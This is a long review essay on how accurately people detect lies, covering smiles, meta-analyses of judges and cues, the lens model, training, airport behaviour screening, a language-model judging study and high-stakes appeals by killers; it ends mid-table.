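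Duchenne studied the face by stimulating its muscles with electricity. Darwin showed 24 people one of Duchenne's photographs, in which the current had pulled up only an old man's mouth. Three couldn't tell what the expression meant, and the others saw some kind of smile but described it in phrases such as "a wicked joke". Viewers evidently noticed that something was missing from the smile.

Duchenne was wrong that people cannot deliberately contract the muscle around the eyes, so his smile is easier to fake than a blush. Ekman accepted that some people could contract it deliberately but thought that most could not. In 2009 the psychologists Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead compared people who smiled at something amusing with people told to pose a smile, and found that Duchenne smiles were about as common in both groups. Sarah Gunnery and colleagues reported in 2013 that many people can make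 the smile on purpose, though their ability varies. This may be partly because a broad grin pushes up the cheeks and wrinkles the skin around the eyes even if the person feels nothing.

Viewers don't rely heavily on the eyes when they judge a smile. Krumhuber and Manstead found that people's judgments depended more on features such as symmetry and duration. The woman in Dijk's photographs posed her embarrassed smile without using the muscle around the eyes, but participants still thought she was amused.

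The moment when a smiling person looks away may reveal more. In a study that Leary and colleagues describe, people with normal smiles looked away just after the smile peaked, while embarrassed people looked away before the peak was over. This difference separates embarrassment from pleasure, but it doesn't show whether someone is lying. In another survey, about 30% of people said they smiled to hide social discomfort, and hiding that is usually harmless.

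Even if nobody could fake a Duchenne smile, it would show only that the person was enjoying something. In Reed's experiment, Duchenne smiles predicted whether people kept their promises no better than other smiles did.

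## How often people detect lies

Blushes and smiles are weak evidence of honesty, so people who judge strangers by them should often be wrong. The standard measure of how often people detect lies is still a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which pools experiments from 206 documents dated 1941 to 2005, about a third of them unpublished. The 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 people. They were right about 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

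### How much the results vary

Few groups of judges had an average accuracy far from 54%. Of the 292 groups that sorted statements into lies and truths, half averaged between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results came from small experiments. In the largest experiment, 161 judges assessed 64 statements each and were right 54.3% of the time.

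Researchers occasionally report accuracy of about 70%. Bond and DePaulo think these results are most likely due to chance, because they come from tests with few statements and hold for only some of the judges or tests. Selective publication doesn't seem to have distorted the average much, since accuracy was 53.2% in published studies and 53.8% in unpublished ones.

In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) explain why the results of small experiments vary so much. In some, 50 judges each assess one statement. If the true accuracy rate is 54%, luck alone could produce a result anywhere from about 40% to 68%. About 40% of the studies in one 2017 meta-analysis used this kind of design.

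Levine and his co-authors analyzed a much larger data set, in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, on subjects such as a favorite vacation destination or their parents' jobs, and lied in about half of their answers. Everyone then judged whether the others' answers were true. Of the 19,348 usable judgments, 55% were correct.

*Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024) found the same gap in accuracy between truths and lies. Its 217 Arabic-speaking observers were right about 79% of the truth-tellers and 47% of the liars, or 63% overall. That total is unusually high, but each observer judged only one interview, and the researchers had told some of them which cues to look for. Children don't seem to be easier to read than adults. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gongola, Scurich and Quas of 45 experiments in which adults judged children's statements also found 54% accuracy.

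### A small advantage and a medium-sized effect

Before 2006, reviews of this research gave contradictory impressions. Those that counted correct answers reported average accuracy of about 57%, and psychologists concluded that people are bad at detecting lies. Reviews that included studies where judges rated honesty on a scale reported average effect sizes (d) of 0.86 to 1.14, which are large by the usual standards.

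Bond and DePaulo calculated the effect size d for all 384 groups of judges in their collection and got about 0.40. This is much smaller than the earlier reviews had found. But it is larger than about 60% of the effects in a survey of 474 topics in social psychology, even though the same ability looks weak when expressed as a percentage.

Here d describes judgments, not the senders' behavior. Bond and DePaulo calculated it by subtracting the share of lies that judges called true from the share of truths that they called true, then dividing by how much individual judges varied. Judges vary little, as Levine, Daiku and Masip point out, so even a small difference between the two shares produces a large d.

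The length of the test also affects d. If equally skilled judges call 61% of truths and 53% of lies true, they will be right 54% of the time on average, however long the test is. But if each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, their scores will vary widely by chance, and d will be about 0.46. With 50 of each, their scores will vary less, and d will be about 1.15. A longer test can therefore raise d even when the judges are no better at detecting lies.

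A d of 0.40 is good evidence that people have some ability to tell lies from truths. More than three quarters of the groups scored above 50%, and Levine and his co-authors say that rounding 54% down to chance is a mistake. But a juror can learn almost nothing from d about whether to trust her impression of one witness. The percentage is a better guide for her, because at 54% accuracy she would be wrong nearly as often as right.

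### Seeing, hearing and reading

Judges are worse at detecting lies with the sound off, though they should do reasonably well if liars gave themselves away through their faces and bodies. The table shows the averages that Bond and DePaulo found for judges given different kinds of recording.

| Recording | Percentage correct | Statements judged true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
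| Sound without video | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Studies that use silent video might differ from other studies in more than the missing sound, so comparisons within the same experiment are more convincing. In those comparisons, judges who watched silent video also did worse than judges who could hear the sender or who only read a transcript. Judges with transcripts, sound, or sound and video did about equally well.

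Bond and DePaulo also separated the silent videos by what they showed. When judges saw only the sender's face, d was 0.01, which is essentially no ability to detect lies. It was −0.15 when they saw only the body and 0.12 when they saw both. The face-only result counts against the popular idea that an attentive observer can read a lie in someone's face. The results fit Ekman and Friesen's claim that people control their faces well, but not their prediction that hands and feet leak more. Only nine groups of judges saw the body alone, however, so Bond and DePaulo regard that prediction as largely untested. The videos may also have contained cues that the judges overlooked.

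*I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) compared transcripts, audio, and video with sound. The researchers expected people who could see the sender to do worse, because they thought appearances distract from the words, but they found no significant difference. This would be expected from Bond and DePaulo's results, since all three groups could read or hear the words.

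Judges also do better if they have seen the sender before. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges with some earlier exposure to the sender were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges without it. Across the whole literature, the difference was smaller (54.2% against 53.4%).

Familiarity also makes people more likely to believe a sender. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo estimated that judges called 62% of statements true when they had seen the sender before and 55% when they had not. People talking to the sender judged about 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for onlookers. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people don't like to imply that someone they are talking to is a liar. Controlled experiments found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups.

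Time to prepare helps liars a little. In experiments that varied it, judges were slightly better at spotting unplanned lies (d = 0.14).

### When most statements are true

If half of all statements are lies, as in these experiments, a judge who calls a statement a lie is right about 56% of the time. Lies are usually less common outside the laboratory. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly avoided fraud, cites several studies showing that most people tell the truth most of the time.

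Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 statements are lies, and that the judge recognizes 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

| | Judged true | Judged a lie | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truths | 549 | 351 | 900 |
| Lies | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Total | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 596 statements, or 60%, which is a higher rate than in the laboratory. But of the 398 statements she calls lies, only 47, or about 12%, are lies. If she had picked statements to accuse at random, 10% would have been lies.

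If b is the share of statements that are lies, her accuracy is

0.61 × (1 − b) + 0.47 × b = 0.61 − 0.14b.

The Park–Levine probability model, as Levine calls it, predicts that people judge 54% of statements correctly when half of them are lies and 47% when all of them are.

The judge calls 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so when she calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is one increase by a factor of 47/39, or about 1.2. Odds of 1 to 9, for example, become 1.2 to 9. Her accusation should therefore hardly change anyone's mind, whatever they thought before.

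These calculations assume that judges are equally suspicious everywhere, which Bond and DePaulo doubt. People have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars who can choose will look for trusting victims. But suspicion mostly changes which mistakes people make. A customs officer who trusts nobody, for example, will disbelieve honest tourists as well as lying smugglers. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (a correlation of −.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths).

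Laboratory judges are probably more suspicious than people usually are, because the experimenter asks them whether each statement is a lie. They judge about 56% of statements true, and Bond and DePaulo think people may believe even more in daily life. If so, people outside the laboratory catch fewer lies as they hear them than the 47% that judges catch, and they mistake fewer honest people for liars.

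*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data to examine truth bias, the **veracity effect** (judges' greater accuracy on truths than on lies) and the consequences of making half of the statements lies in almost every experiment. It uses truth-default theory, which holds that people passively presume honesty until something triggers a judgment that they are hearing a lie (Levine and Street, *Lie–truth judgments*, 2024).

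Software detects lies more accurately than people do, but like people, it flags mostly true statements when lies are rare. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of 3,653 machine learning models that classify statements as true or false from their wording, found an average accuracy of 74.4%. If a program were that accurate on both lies and truths, and 10% of statements were lies, only about 24% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

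The 74.4% figure may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. About 42% of the reports in the meta-analysis dealt with fake reviews, and only about 12% clearly specified how the researchers knew which statements were false. The models analyze words, so their success is not evidence that faces reveal lies.

### Police officers and other professionals

People who hear lies at work do not appear to detect them better than other people do. Bond and DePaulo's collection included 2,842 people whom researchers regarded as experts, such as police officers, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts did no better (d = −0.025). Across all the studies, experts were right 54.5% of the time and others 53.3%, but that gap almost disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies.

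Professionals seem to be more skeptical. They judged 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant when both groups judged the same statements. This skepticism would help only where lies are common, because elsewhere it mainly leads to more false accusations.

In a 2006 meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer, law enforcement officers and other professional lie catchers averaged 55.5% accuracy at detecting lies, and students averaged 54.2%. Officers with more years of experience were no more accurate.

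Detectives normally ask the questions, know the case and can check the answers. These experiments remove most of those advantages, so they provide little evidence of how well detectives solve crimes. A detective may be good at questioning a burglar about an alibi but bad at judging whether a student is lying from a 52-second description of a holiday. The experiments are still evidence against the narrower claim that years of hearing lies teach people to spot them from a stranger's manner.

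### Whether a few people have a gift

People could average 54% even if a few were nearly always right. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman believe such people exist. According to Bower's Science News article *Lie defectives*, the two found that a minority of psychotherapists quickly recognized lies about feelings, and that insightful police officers readily recognized lies about crimes.

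Luck makes it hard to test whether some people are unusually good at detecting lies. If 1,000 people guessed at random on 16 statements, about 38 of them would get at least 12 right, a score of 75%. A researcher who gave only one test could easily mistake them for gifted lie detectors. If those 38 took a second test with new statements, probably only one or two would score that high again.

In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis that dealt with this problem by estimating how much judges would differ if the tests were infinitely long, so that luck played no part. Using the results of 142 laboratory studies, with 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders, they estimated that judges would differ very little. Bower reports that the best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better in this analysis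 either.

The data that Levine and his co-authors analyzed also suggest that judges differ little in skill. Each of the 50 judges made nearly 400 judgments, and the standard deviation of their scores was 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points even if all the judges were equally skilled.

Senders differ more than judges do. In the same data, judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across senders, and Bond and DePaulo estimated in 2008 that senders vary about seven times as much as judges. Much of this is because some people seem honest and others dishonest whether or not they are lying. Judges believed credible-looking liars more often than they believed truth-tellers who didn't look credible. People who are nervous or avert their gaze tend to seem dishonest.

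O'Sullivan disagreed, arguing that there are real differences "if you pick your subjects appropriately", and that skill may be specific to the kinds of lie a person deals with at work. She has a point, because the 2008 analysis could have missed a few exceptional judges. If 20 of the 19,801 judges had been extraordinary, the estimated spread would hardly have changed, and a test built on students' lies might not have revealed their talent anyway. But those who believe such people exist still have to find them and show that they keep scoring well with new senders. A police force that wanted to recruit them would need to test them repeatedly in the same way.

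Levine, Daiku and Masip list age, education, cognitive ability and personality traits such as extroversion among the characteristics unrelated to accuracy at detecting lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which people with more general trust in others were more inclined to believe statements but no better at telling which were true. Kikuchi found that only trusting people could predict who would cooperate in a game, but this doesn't strictly conflict with the replication, since predicting a stranger's choice is a different task from judging whether a statement is a lie.

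### Confidence

Most people overestimate how well they detect lies. In *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), 221 adults aged 18 to 36 and 109 aged 55 to 91 watched videos of a person describing a picture, either truthfully or falsely. Both groups performed at around chance level and overestimated how well they would do. Both also said they relied more on nonverbal cues than on what people said, although Bond and DePaulo's comparison of silent video with transcripts suggests that words are the better guide.

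The older adults were more confident in their individual judgments, though they were no less accurate than the younger ones. An earlier study, *Younger and older adults' lie-detection and credibility judgments of children's coached reports* (O'Connor, Lyon and Evans, 2019), found a clearer effect of age. Its older participants were worse than the younger ones at telling children's lies from truths, more inclined to believe the children, and more confident. Greater confidence did not go with greater accuracy in either study, but the statements they used were so different that it's hard to say whether age matters in general.

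People who are more confident in their judgments of whether someone is lying are barely more accurate. In a 1997 meta-analysis of 18 studies, DePaulo and others found a correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy. A jury would therefore gain almost nothing by giving extra weight to its most confident member's opinion about whether a witness is lying.

People are probably overconfident partly because they seldom learn about their mistakes. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study in which people described how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned the liar's behavior at the time. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A man who learns in March that his business partner lied to him in January may remember that the partner seemed shifty, but nothing prompts him to remember the lies he never discovered, or the honest people who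 seemed just as shifty.

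## Why detection is so poor: weak cues or poor judges

People could fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars and honest people behave so much alike that there is little to find. The answer matters for police training, because a good lecture should help officers who have false beliefs about liars but won't help if the signs are missing.

For a long time most researchers blamed the judges, because people's stated beliefs about liars are mostly wrong. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, cites a survey of 58 countries. In 51 of them, people most often said that liars behave differently with their eyes. People also said that liars fidget, shift their posture and stumble over words.

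### What liars do differently

In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. Most of the cues had little or no connection with lying. Liars didn't look away more than truth-tellers, and fidgeting, blushing and speech errors didn't indicate lying either. Liars did speak in a slightly higher voice, and their pupils were more dilated. They also talked for less time, gave fewer details and told stories that were somewhat less plausible and less logically ordered.

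Even the cues that worked were weak. The median effect size (d) in the collection was 0.10, ignoring the direction of the difference. With a cue that weak, a randomly chosen liar shows more of it than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 53 times in 100.

Some studies have reported much stronger cues, and a few researchers recommend using them in practice. Small samples are one reason to doubt these findings. Suppose a cue has a true d of 0.10, and a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The difference will be statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64, more than six times the true value. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies of this cue will be the ones in which chance exaggerated it.

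Simulations based on the published research suggest that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. They also indicate that the literature contains too little information to show whether a given cue is real. Reported effects tend to shrink as researchers study a cue for longer, which would be expected if the early results were partly luck.

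### The lens model

Even if the cues are weak, judges could also be misusing the little information they have. Hartwig and Bond separated the two problems with the **lens model**, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. In this model, a judge uses cues to infer something he can't see, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Each cue has some connection with the truth and some influence on the judge, and the judge is using the cues well if the two match.

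Researchers measure how the senders behaved and see which of them judges disbelieved, so the method doesn't depend on the reasons judges give. Hartwig and Bond did this for 66 cues, using 153 groups of senders, and compared the results with DePaulo's data on actual lies. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means that people showed more of the behavior when they lied, or that judges disbelieved them more when they showed it.

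| Behavior or impression | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeming competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seeming ambivalent or inconsistent | .49 | .19 |
| Plausible story | −.47 | −.11 |
| Uncertain voice | .43 | .14 |
| Detailed story | −.37 | −.20 |
| Seeming nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Averted gaze | .28 | .05 |
| High-pitched voice | .07 | .14 |

Judges mostly associate cues with lying in the right direction, but much too strongly. They distrust people who tell vague or implausible stories, and liars do tell such stories a little more often. Across the 57 cues with enough data on both judgments and actual lying, cues more strongly associated with being judged a liar also tended to be more strongly associated with lying (the two sets of correlations were correlated at .59). But the average cue was almost three times as strongly related to being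 judged a liar as to lying. After Hartwig and Bond corrected for this exaggeration, only arm movement still differed significantly in how it related to the two. Judges took it as a sign of lying, but the scant evidence on actual lying, from 52 people, suggests that liars move their arms less.

Thirty other cues influenced judges more than averted gaze did, although people around the world name the eyes first when asked how they spot a liar. Hartwig and Bond infer that people don't know how they judge honesty. In their view, people repeat a common theory about nervous liars when asked, but judge by intuitions that are more accurate.

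Judges use many cues at once, so Hartwig and Bond also looked at combinations. Their equation is

accuracy = (how well behavior predicts lying) × (how well behavior predicts judgments) × (how well the two predictions match).

All of these are correlations. To get the first number on the right, a researcher finds the weighted combination of cues that best predicts who lied. The second comes from the combination that best predicts whom the judges disbelieved. The third is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. Hartwig and Bond's estimates were

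.21 = .36 × .63 × .93.

By these figures, judges weight the cues almost as well as they could. The smallest number, .36, measures how much the senders' behavior reveals. The next table shows what accuracy would be if one or two of the numbers changed.

| Change | Accuracy (correlation) |
| --- | --- |
| None | .21 |
| Judges weight the cues perfectly | .23 |
| Judges apply their present weights with perfect consistency | .33 |
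| Judges do both | .36 |
| Behavior predicts lying as well as cues predict other things people judge (.80) | .47 |

The .80 in the last row comes from a review of 249 lens model studies on subjects other than lying. People in those studies reached an average accuracy of .56, even though their weighting of cues matched the best weighting less closely than it does when people judge lies (.80 against .93). So people detect lies poorly because liars give them much weaker cues, not because they are unusually bad at using cues.

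The .93 match is less certain than it looks. No study had measured it, so Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing .21 by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies. They also had to assume that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the measured cues. If judges do pick up a little, as people do in other kinds of judgment, the match falls to between .73 and .86. That is still a good match, but it leaves judges more room to improve.

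Some of the agreement may also come from how researchers measure impressions. Someone who watches a video and rates the speaker as "ambivalent" may already suspect a lie, so the rating could partly be another judgment of honesty. The comparison also leaves out cues that nobody has tested against real lies. Judges were less likely to disbelieve people with a baby face (−.37), but a baby face can't reveal whether a particular statement is true, since the speaker has the same face for every statement.

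How well judges match the cues also varies between experiments. In 25 groups of senders where the same study measured both cues to lying and cues to being disbelieved, the match between the two ranged from −.68 to .97, and judges were more accurate where it was higher. Poor judgment therefore reduces accuracy in some experiments, even though weak cues explain most of the failure overall.

### How far combined cues could go

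A judge who used every measurable cue perfectly would still make many mistakes. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 groups of senders for which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from at least two cues. The formulas' predictions correlated .52 with whether senders were actually lying.

A formula fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data, because some of its weights reflect accidents of the original sample. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would drop to .42 with new statements, which is equivalent to about 68% correct. The .36 from their earlier work converts to about 65%. These are the best estimates of how accurately lies can be detected from the behaviors researchers have measured so far, in statements like the ones they have recorded.

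Human judges work under worse conditions than the researchers who build formulas for detecting lies. A researcher has many lies and truths told in similar circumstances, knows which are which, and has time to count every pause. A customs officer has only one traveler to go on and doesn't know whether that traveler is lying.

In the typical study, the strongest single cue correlated .43 with lying, not much less than the whole formula did. But the strongest cue differed from study to study, and Hartwig and Bond identified it after seeing the results. Choosing a cue this way exaggerates its strength, for the same reason that small samples do.

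UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes an analysis of public appeals in which the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy from a combination of a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess". The findings didn't carry over when she applied them to new appeals.

### The case for nonverbal cues

In *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) argue that psychologists generalize far too broadly when they conclude from DePaulo's meta-analysis that the body gives little sign of lying. Most studies in the meta-analysis used trivial lies with no consequences. Very few had people lie about a crime or a plan to someone who would decide whether to believe them, which is the situation that interests the police.

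They also object that DePaulo's team analyzed each cue separately. A frightened liar might reveal her fear in her voice, while one who enjoys fooling people might reveal his pleasure in his face, so no single cue would work for everybody even if every liar revealed something. Some of the original studies had done better by combining cues. A 1993 study found a correlation of .83 between lying and a combination of seven kinds of nonverbal behavior, and a 1985 study predicted deception with 85% accuracy. The critics list more than a dozen later studies in which clusters of nonverbal cues distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

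Their third complaint, about the face, is correct. The studies in the 2003 meta-analysis recorded such things as raised brows and general pleasantness, but none of the analyses tested whether expressions of particular emotions distinguished lies from truths. Nobody had yet published a test of microexpressions in a peer-reviewed journal, so the meta-analysis is not evidence against them.

The argument about clusters is weaker. Matsumoto and Wilson cite 68% as the result of a meta-analysis of nonverbal clusters, but on average 48% of the cues in its formulas concerned what people said, while only 20% were visible behaviors and 11% were qualities of the voice. Formulas with more visible cues didn't do significantly better or worse, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that nonverbal cues are useless, but it can't show that they reach 68% on their own.

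A formula built from many cues and few people also tends to produce high figures in single studies, like the .83. Matsumoto and Wilson acknowledge this problem in a footnote and say existing methods can reduce it but may not remove it.

Vrij and colleagues had already done a narrower count of DePaulo's results, limited to the 50 cues that at least six studies had examined. Of these, 35 were at least partly nonverbal, and 25 of those 35 had no significant relationship with lying. Matsumoto and Wilson don't dispute the count, but they do dispute its relevance to combinations of cues.

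They take most seriously the objection that honest people are under stress too, and they answer it by comparing each person's reactions to different questions. In Matsumoto's checkpoint experiment, liars showed more negative expressions on the questions they had to lie about than on harmless ones, while truth-tellers showed fewer. Someone who was tense throughout an interview would not show the liars' pattern, but an innocent person might if the accusing question frightened him. A man whose brother has been to prison for theft, for example, might stay calm about his holiday and stiffen when an officer asks about a stolen phone.

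Matsumoto and Wilson say that studies of serious lies have always found differences in facial expressions of emotion. The five papers they cite for this come from two research groups, one of them Matsumoto's own, and both men work for the training company Humintell. Even so, they treat a behavior only as a sign that a speaker has something on his mind that he hasn't said, which may or may not be a lie, and they advise interviewers to ask more questions. They say the same of verbal cues, since an honest witness can also contradict herself.

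### Teaching judges, or asking better questions

If the lens model is right, training in the right cues should help only a little, because judges already tend to use them. Hartwig and Bond report that most training programs had little or no effect. In a 2005 experiment, people improved slightly whether they were taught real cues or cues that have nothing to do with lying. Perhaps any training makes people pay closer attention.

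In a 2016 meta-analysis of 30 studies, Valerie Hauch and colleagues found that training produced a small-to-medium improvement in lie detection overall. The improvement was larger when the training covered what people said, and small when it covered nonverbal behavior. This fits the table above, where the amount of detail is a better guide to lying than gaze or nervousness. Trained judges caught more lies but were no better at recognizing truths.

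Detail is a useful enough cue that judges might do better if they ignored everything else. In 2023, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies with written statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. People who judged however they liked performed at chance, while those told to rely only on how detailed a statement was could consistently tell lies from truths.

This is compatible with the lens model, because people with sound instincts may still apply them inconsistently, disbelieving one speaker for her vagueness and the next for his voice. Following a single rule stops them from switching between cues. Based on DePaulo's average figure, someone who sorted statements by detail alone, and measured it perfectly, would be right about 58% of the time. But a liar who knows the rule can add details, perhaps from a real event, and an honest person with a poor memory will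 seem to be lying.

Removing the video doesn't seem to help judges detect lies, since they do about as well with video and sound as with sound alone or a transcript.

If weak cues are the main problem, an investigator should gain more by making liars behave differently. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase and others only moved the briefcase, so both groups left fingerprints on it. When the interviewer mentioned the fingerprints at the start, thieves and innocent people both gave plausible explanations, and judges couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase without mentioning the fingerprints, many thieves denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence.

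Other interviewers make lying harder, for example by asking people to tell their story backward, which should be more difficult for liars than for people who remember what happened. Matsumoto and Wilson quote critics who say that judges in one experiment were right about 58% of backward accounts and 46% of ordinary ones. Accuracy of 58% is better, but still a weak basis for an arrest.

### Language models as judges

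A language model doesn't get tired and can apply the same standard to every statement, so it might judge more consistently than a person. In 12 experiments reported in 2025, the communication researchers David Markowitz and Timothy Levine used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to simulate more than 19,000 judges with different personas. The model judged recordings and transcripts of people who were lying or telling the truth.

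The model did best on statements about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and called 71.7% of statements true. On interrogations of people suspected of cheating, its bias reversed, and it judged more than three quarters of the suspects to be liars. Most people in such interviews are honest, and when the researchers used a realistic proportion of cheaters, the model's accuracy fell to about 16%. Human judges had classified these interviews with more than 70% accuracy.

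Markowitz and Levine advise against using such models to detect lies. The 19,000 simulated judges were all the same model and probably shared its errors, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The model is also old, and newer ones may well do better. But a newer model would still have to find the lie in the recording, where the measured cues are weak. It could gain more by comparing what a person says with documents or earlier statements, as a detective does.

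### Behavior detection at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration ran a program called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques to spot dangerous passengers by their behavior. If a passenger showed enough signs of stress, fear or deception, officers took the passenger aside for a talk and extra screening, and sometimes called the police.

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Transportation Security Administration's program for identifying suspicious airport passengers by their behavior. The TSA had spent about $900 million on the program since 2007. The auditors reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behavior at chance or slightly better. Officers also picked out passengers at widely different rates from airport to airport, which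 suggested that they were applying the program's list of behavioral signs differently.

The agency's parent department had concluded from its own study that the officers found more high-risk passengers than random selection did. The auditors judged this result inconclusive because of flaws in the study's design and data, and recommended that the agency limit further funding until it had better evidence.

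Even a very good set of indicators would work poorly in an airport. Suppose that one passenger in 1,000 is carrying something illegal and that officers could classify both smugglers and other passengers with 68% accuracy, the rate Hartwig and Bond's formulas achieved. The officers would stop about 470 people for each smuggler they found, and would still miss about a third of the smugglers.

In 2017 the auditors asked the agency for evidence supporting its revised list of 36 behavioral indicators. They found that 175 of the 178 sources it supplied provided no valid evidence for the indicators they were meant to support, and that most were things like news articles and opinion pieces. The agency had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 indicators. It did have relevant research in its files. The American Civil Liberties Union has posted a copy of *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* that carries the agency's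 page stamps.

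## Whether high-stakes lies leak more emotion

Critics of the laboratory research say it finds so little leaked emotion because its liars have little at stake. A student who invents a holiday for a psychology experiment has much less to lose than a smuggler at an airport. Frank and Ekman argued in 1997 that high stakes make liars feel the fear, guilt and disgust that give them away. On this view, judges get only about 54% of laboratory statements right because the liars have no strong emotions to hide.

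Some psychologists add that trying hard to seem honest can backfire, which they call the motivational impairment effect. In their 2014 meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond describe two early experiments on it. In 1981 Krauss found that highly motivated liars were less convincing than others. In 1983 DePaulo, Lanier and Davis found that motivation made lies easier to detect when observers had access to the liars' nonverbal behavior, but harder when they had only the words. A desperate job applicant might therefore write a more convincing false résumé than a relaxed applicant would, but be less convincing in the interview.

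### Comparing lies with low and high stakes

Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies in which researchers varied how much the senders wanted to succeed. Judges distinguished lies from truths slightly better when the senders were motivated (d = 0.17). Overall, judges beat guessing by four percentage points (d of about 0.40), so the senders' motivation probably improves judges' accuracy by only one or two points.

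They also compared all the studies that gave senders a motive with those that did not. Judges were about equally accurate in both, but they believed motivated senders less often.

| | No special motivation | Motivated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments that were correct | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| Statements judged true | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Statements judged true, silent video only | 54.4% | 46.8% |

Adjusting for other differences between the studies shrinks the gap in the second row to 1.5 points. Motivation did not affect how honest people sounded when judges could only hear them.

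Bond and DePaulo think people who fear they won't be believed start to resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. They also doubt that high stakes make liars feel guiltier, because someone with a great deal to lose can easily justify a lie. Judges of silent video are right about half the time on average, so they will disbelieve slightly more than half of the honest people who are strongly motivated to convince them. Defendants in court usually have that motivation.

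DePaulo's 2003 meta-analysis of cues gives the critics more support. As Wright Whelan and colleagues summarize it, cues to lying were stronger when senders were highly motivated and when they lied about transgressions, even if the stakes were fairly low. This is consistent with the results for judges, because a slightly stronger cue may be of little use to someone who also sees honest people looking nervous. The finding about transgressions is hard to interpret. In a mock theft, for example, the liars have usually stolen something and the truth-tellers haven't, so the two groups might behave differently even without being questioned.

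Hartwig and Bond tested the critics' claim with their statistical formulas, which predict lying from several cues at once. The predictions correlated .55 with actual lying in the 16 groups of highly motivated senders, .48 in the 41 moderately motivated groups and .54 in the 86 groups with no special motivation. The correlation was .55 for statements that involved strong emotion and .51 for the rest. None of these differences was statistically significant.

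The liars in the 16 highly motivated groups had lied of their own accord, mostly to cover up a crime, and a few had made false allegations of sexual abuse. Sixteen groups are too few to rule out a modest difference, and all these correlations would probably be lower with new statements. But if serious lies were as easy to detect as the critics suggest, a larger difference should have appeared.

Hartwig and Bond's explanation is that high stakes affect honest people too, so guilty and innocent suspects may both behave differently from a student in a laboratory without differing much from each other.

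Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke suggested in 2010 that serious lies may produce different cues, though this would not necessarily make the lies easier to detect overall. Researchers would have to study serious lies directly to find out.

### Murderers who appeal for help

Some killers, such as Christopher Watts, lie on television by pleading for the return of a relative they murdered, and investigators often establish the truth later. Markey et al. (2022) give reasons to expect strong cues in emergency calls about homicides, a related case. A killer who calls soon after the crime has had little time to rehearse and probably doesn't know how an innocent caller would behave.

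*Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) is the best-known study of appeals for missing relatives. It covers 78 appeals from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers classed 35 as deceptive because a court had convicted the speaker of involvement in the relative's death and there was strong evidence, such as the victim's blood, security footage or a confession that the speaker never withdrew. In 34 of the 43 genuine cases, a court had convicted someone else. In the other nine, the missing person had died by suicide, was alive with an abductor or turned up with no sign of foul play.

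Coders who did not know which speakers were guilty labeled the emotion in the upper and lower halves of the face in each of 74,731 video frames. Over the whole appeal, 56% of the genuine speakers showed sadness in the upper face, compared with 31% of the killers. The killers more often raised the upper lip as people do in disgust (40% versus 16%).

The researchers expected the clearest differences in the direct appeal, when the speaker asks the public, the abductor or the missing person for help, because a killer making that appeal is asking for something he knows is impossible. Fifty-two of the videos included a direct appeal, half of them by killers. Four cues differed significantly between the killers and the other speakers.

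| Cue in the direct appeal | Genuine (26 people) | Deceptive (26 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise in the upper face | 5 people | 15 people |
| Happiness in the lower face | 6 people | 13 people |
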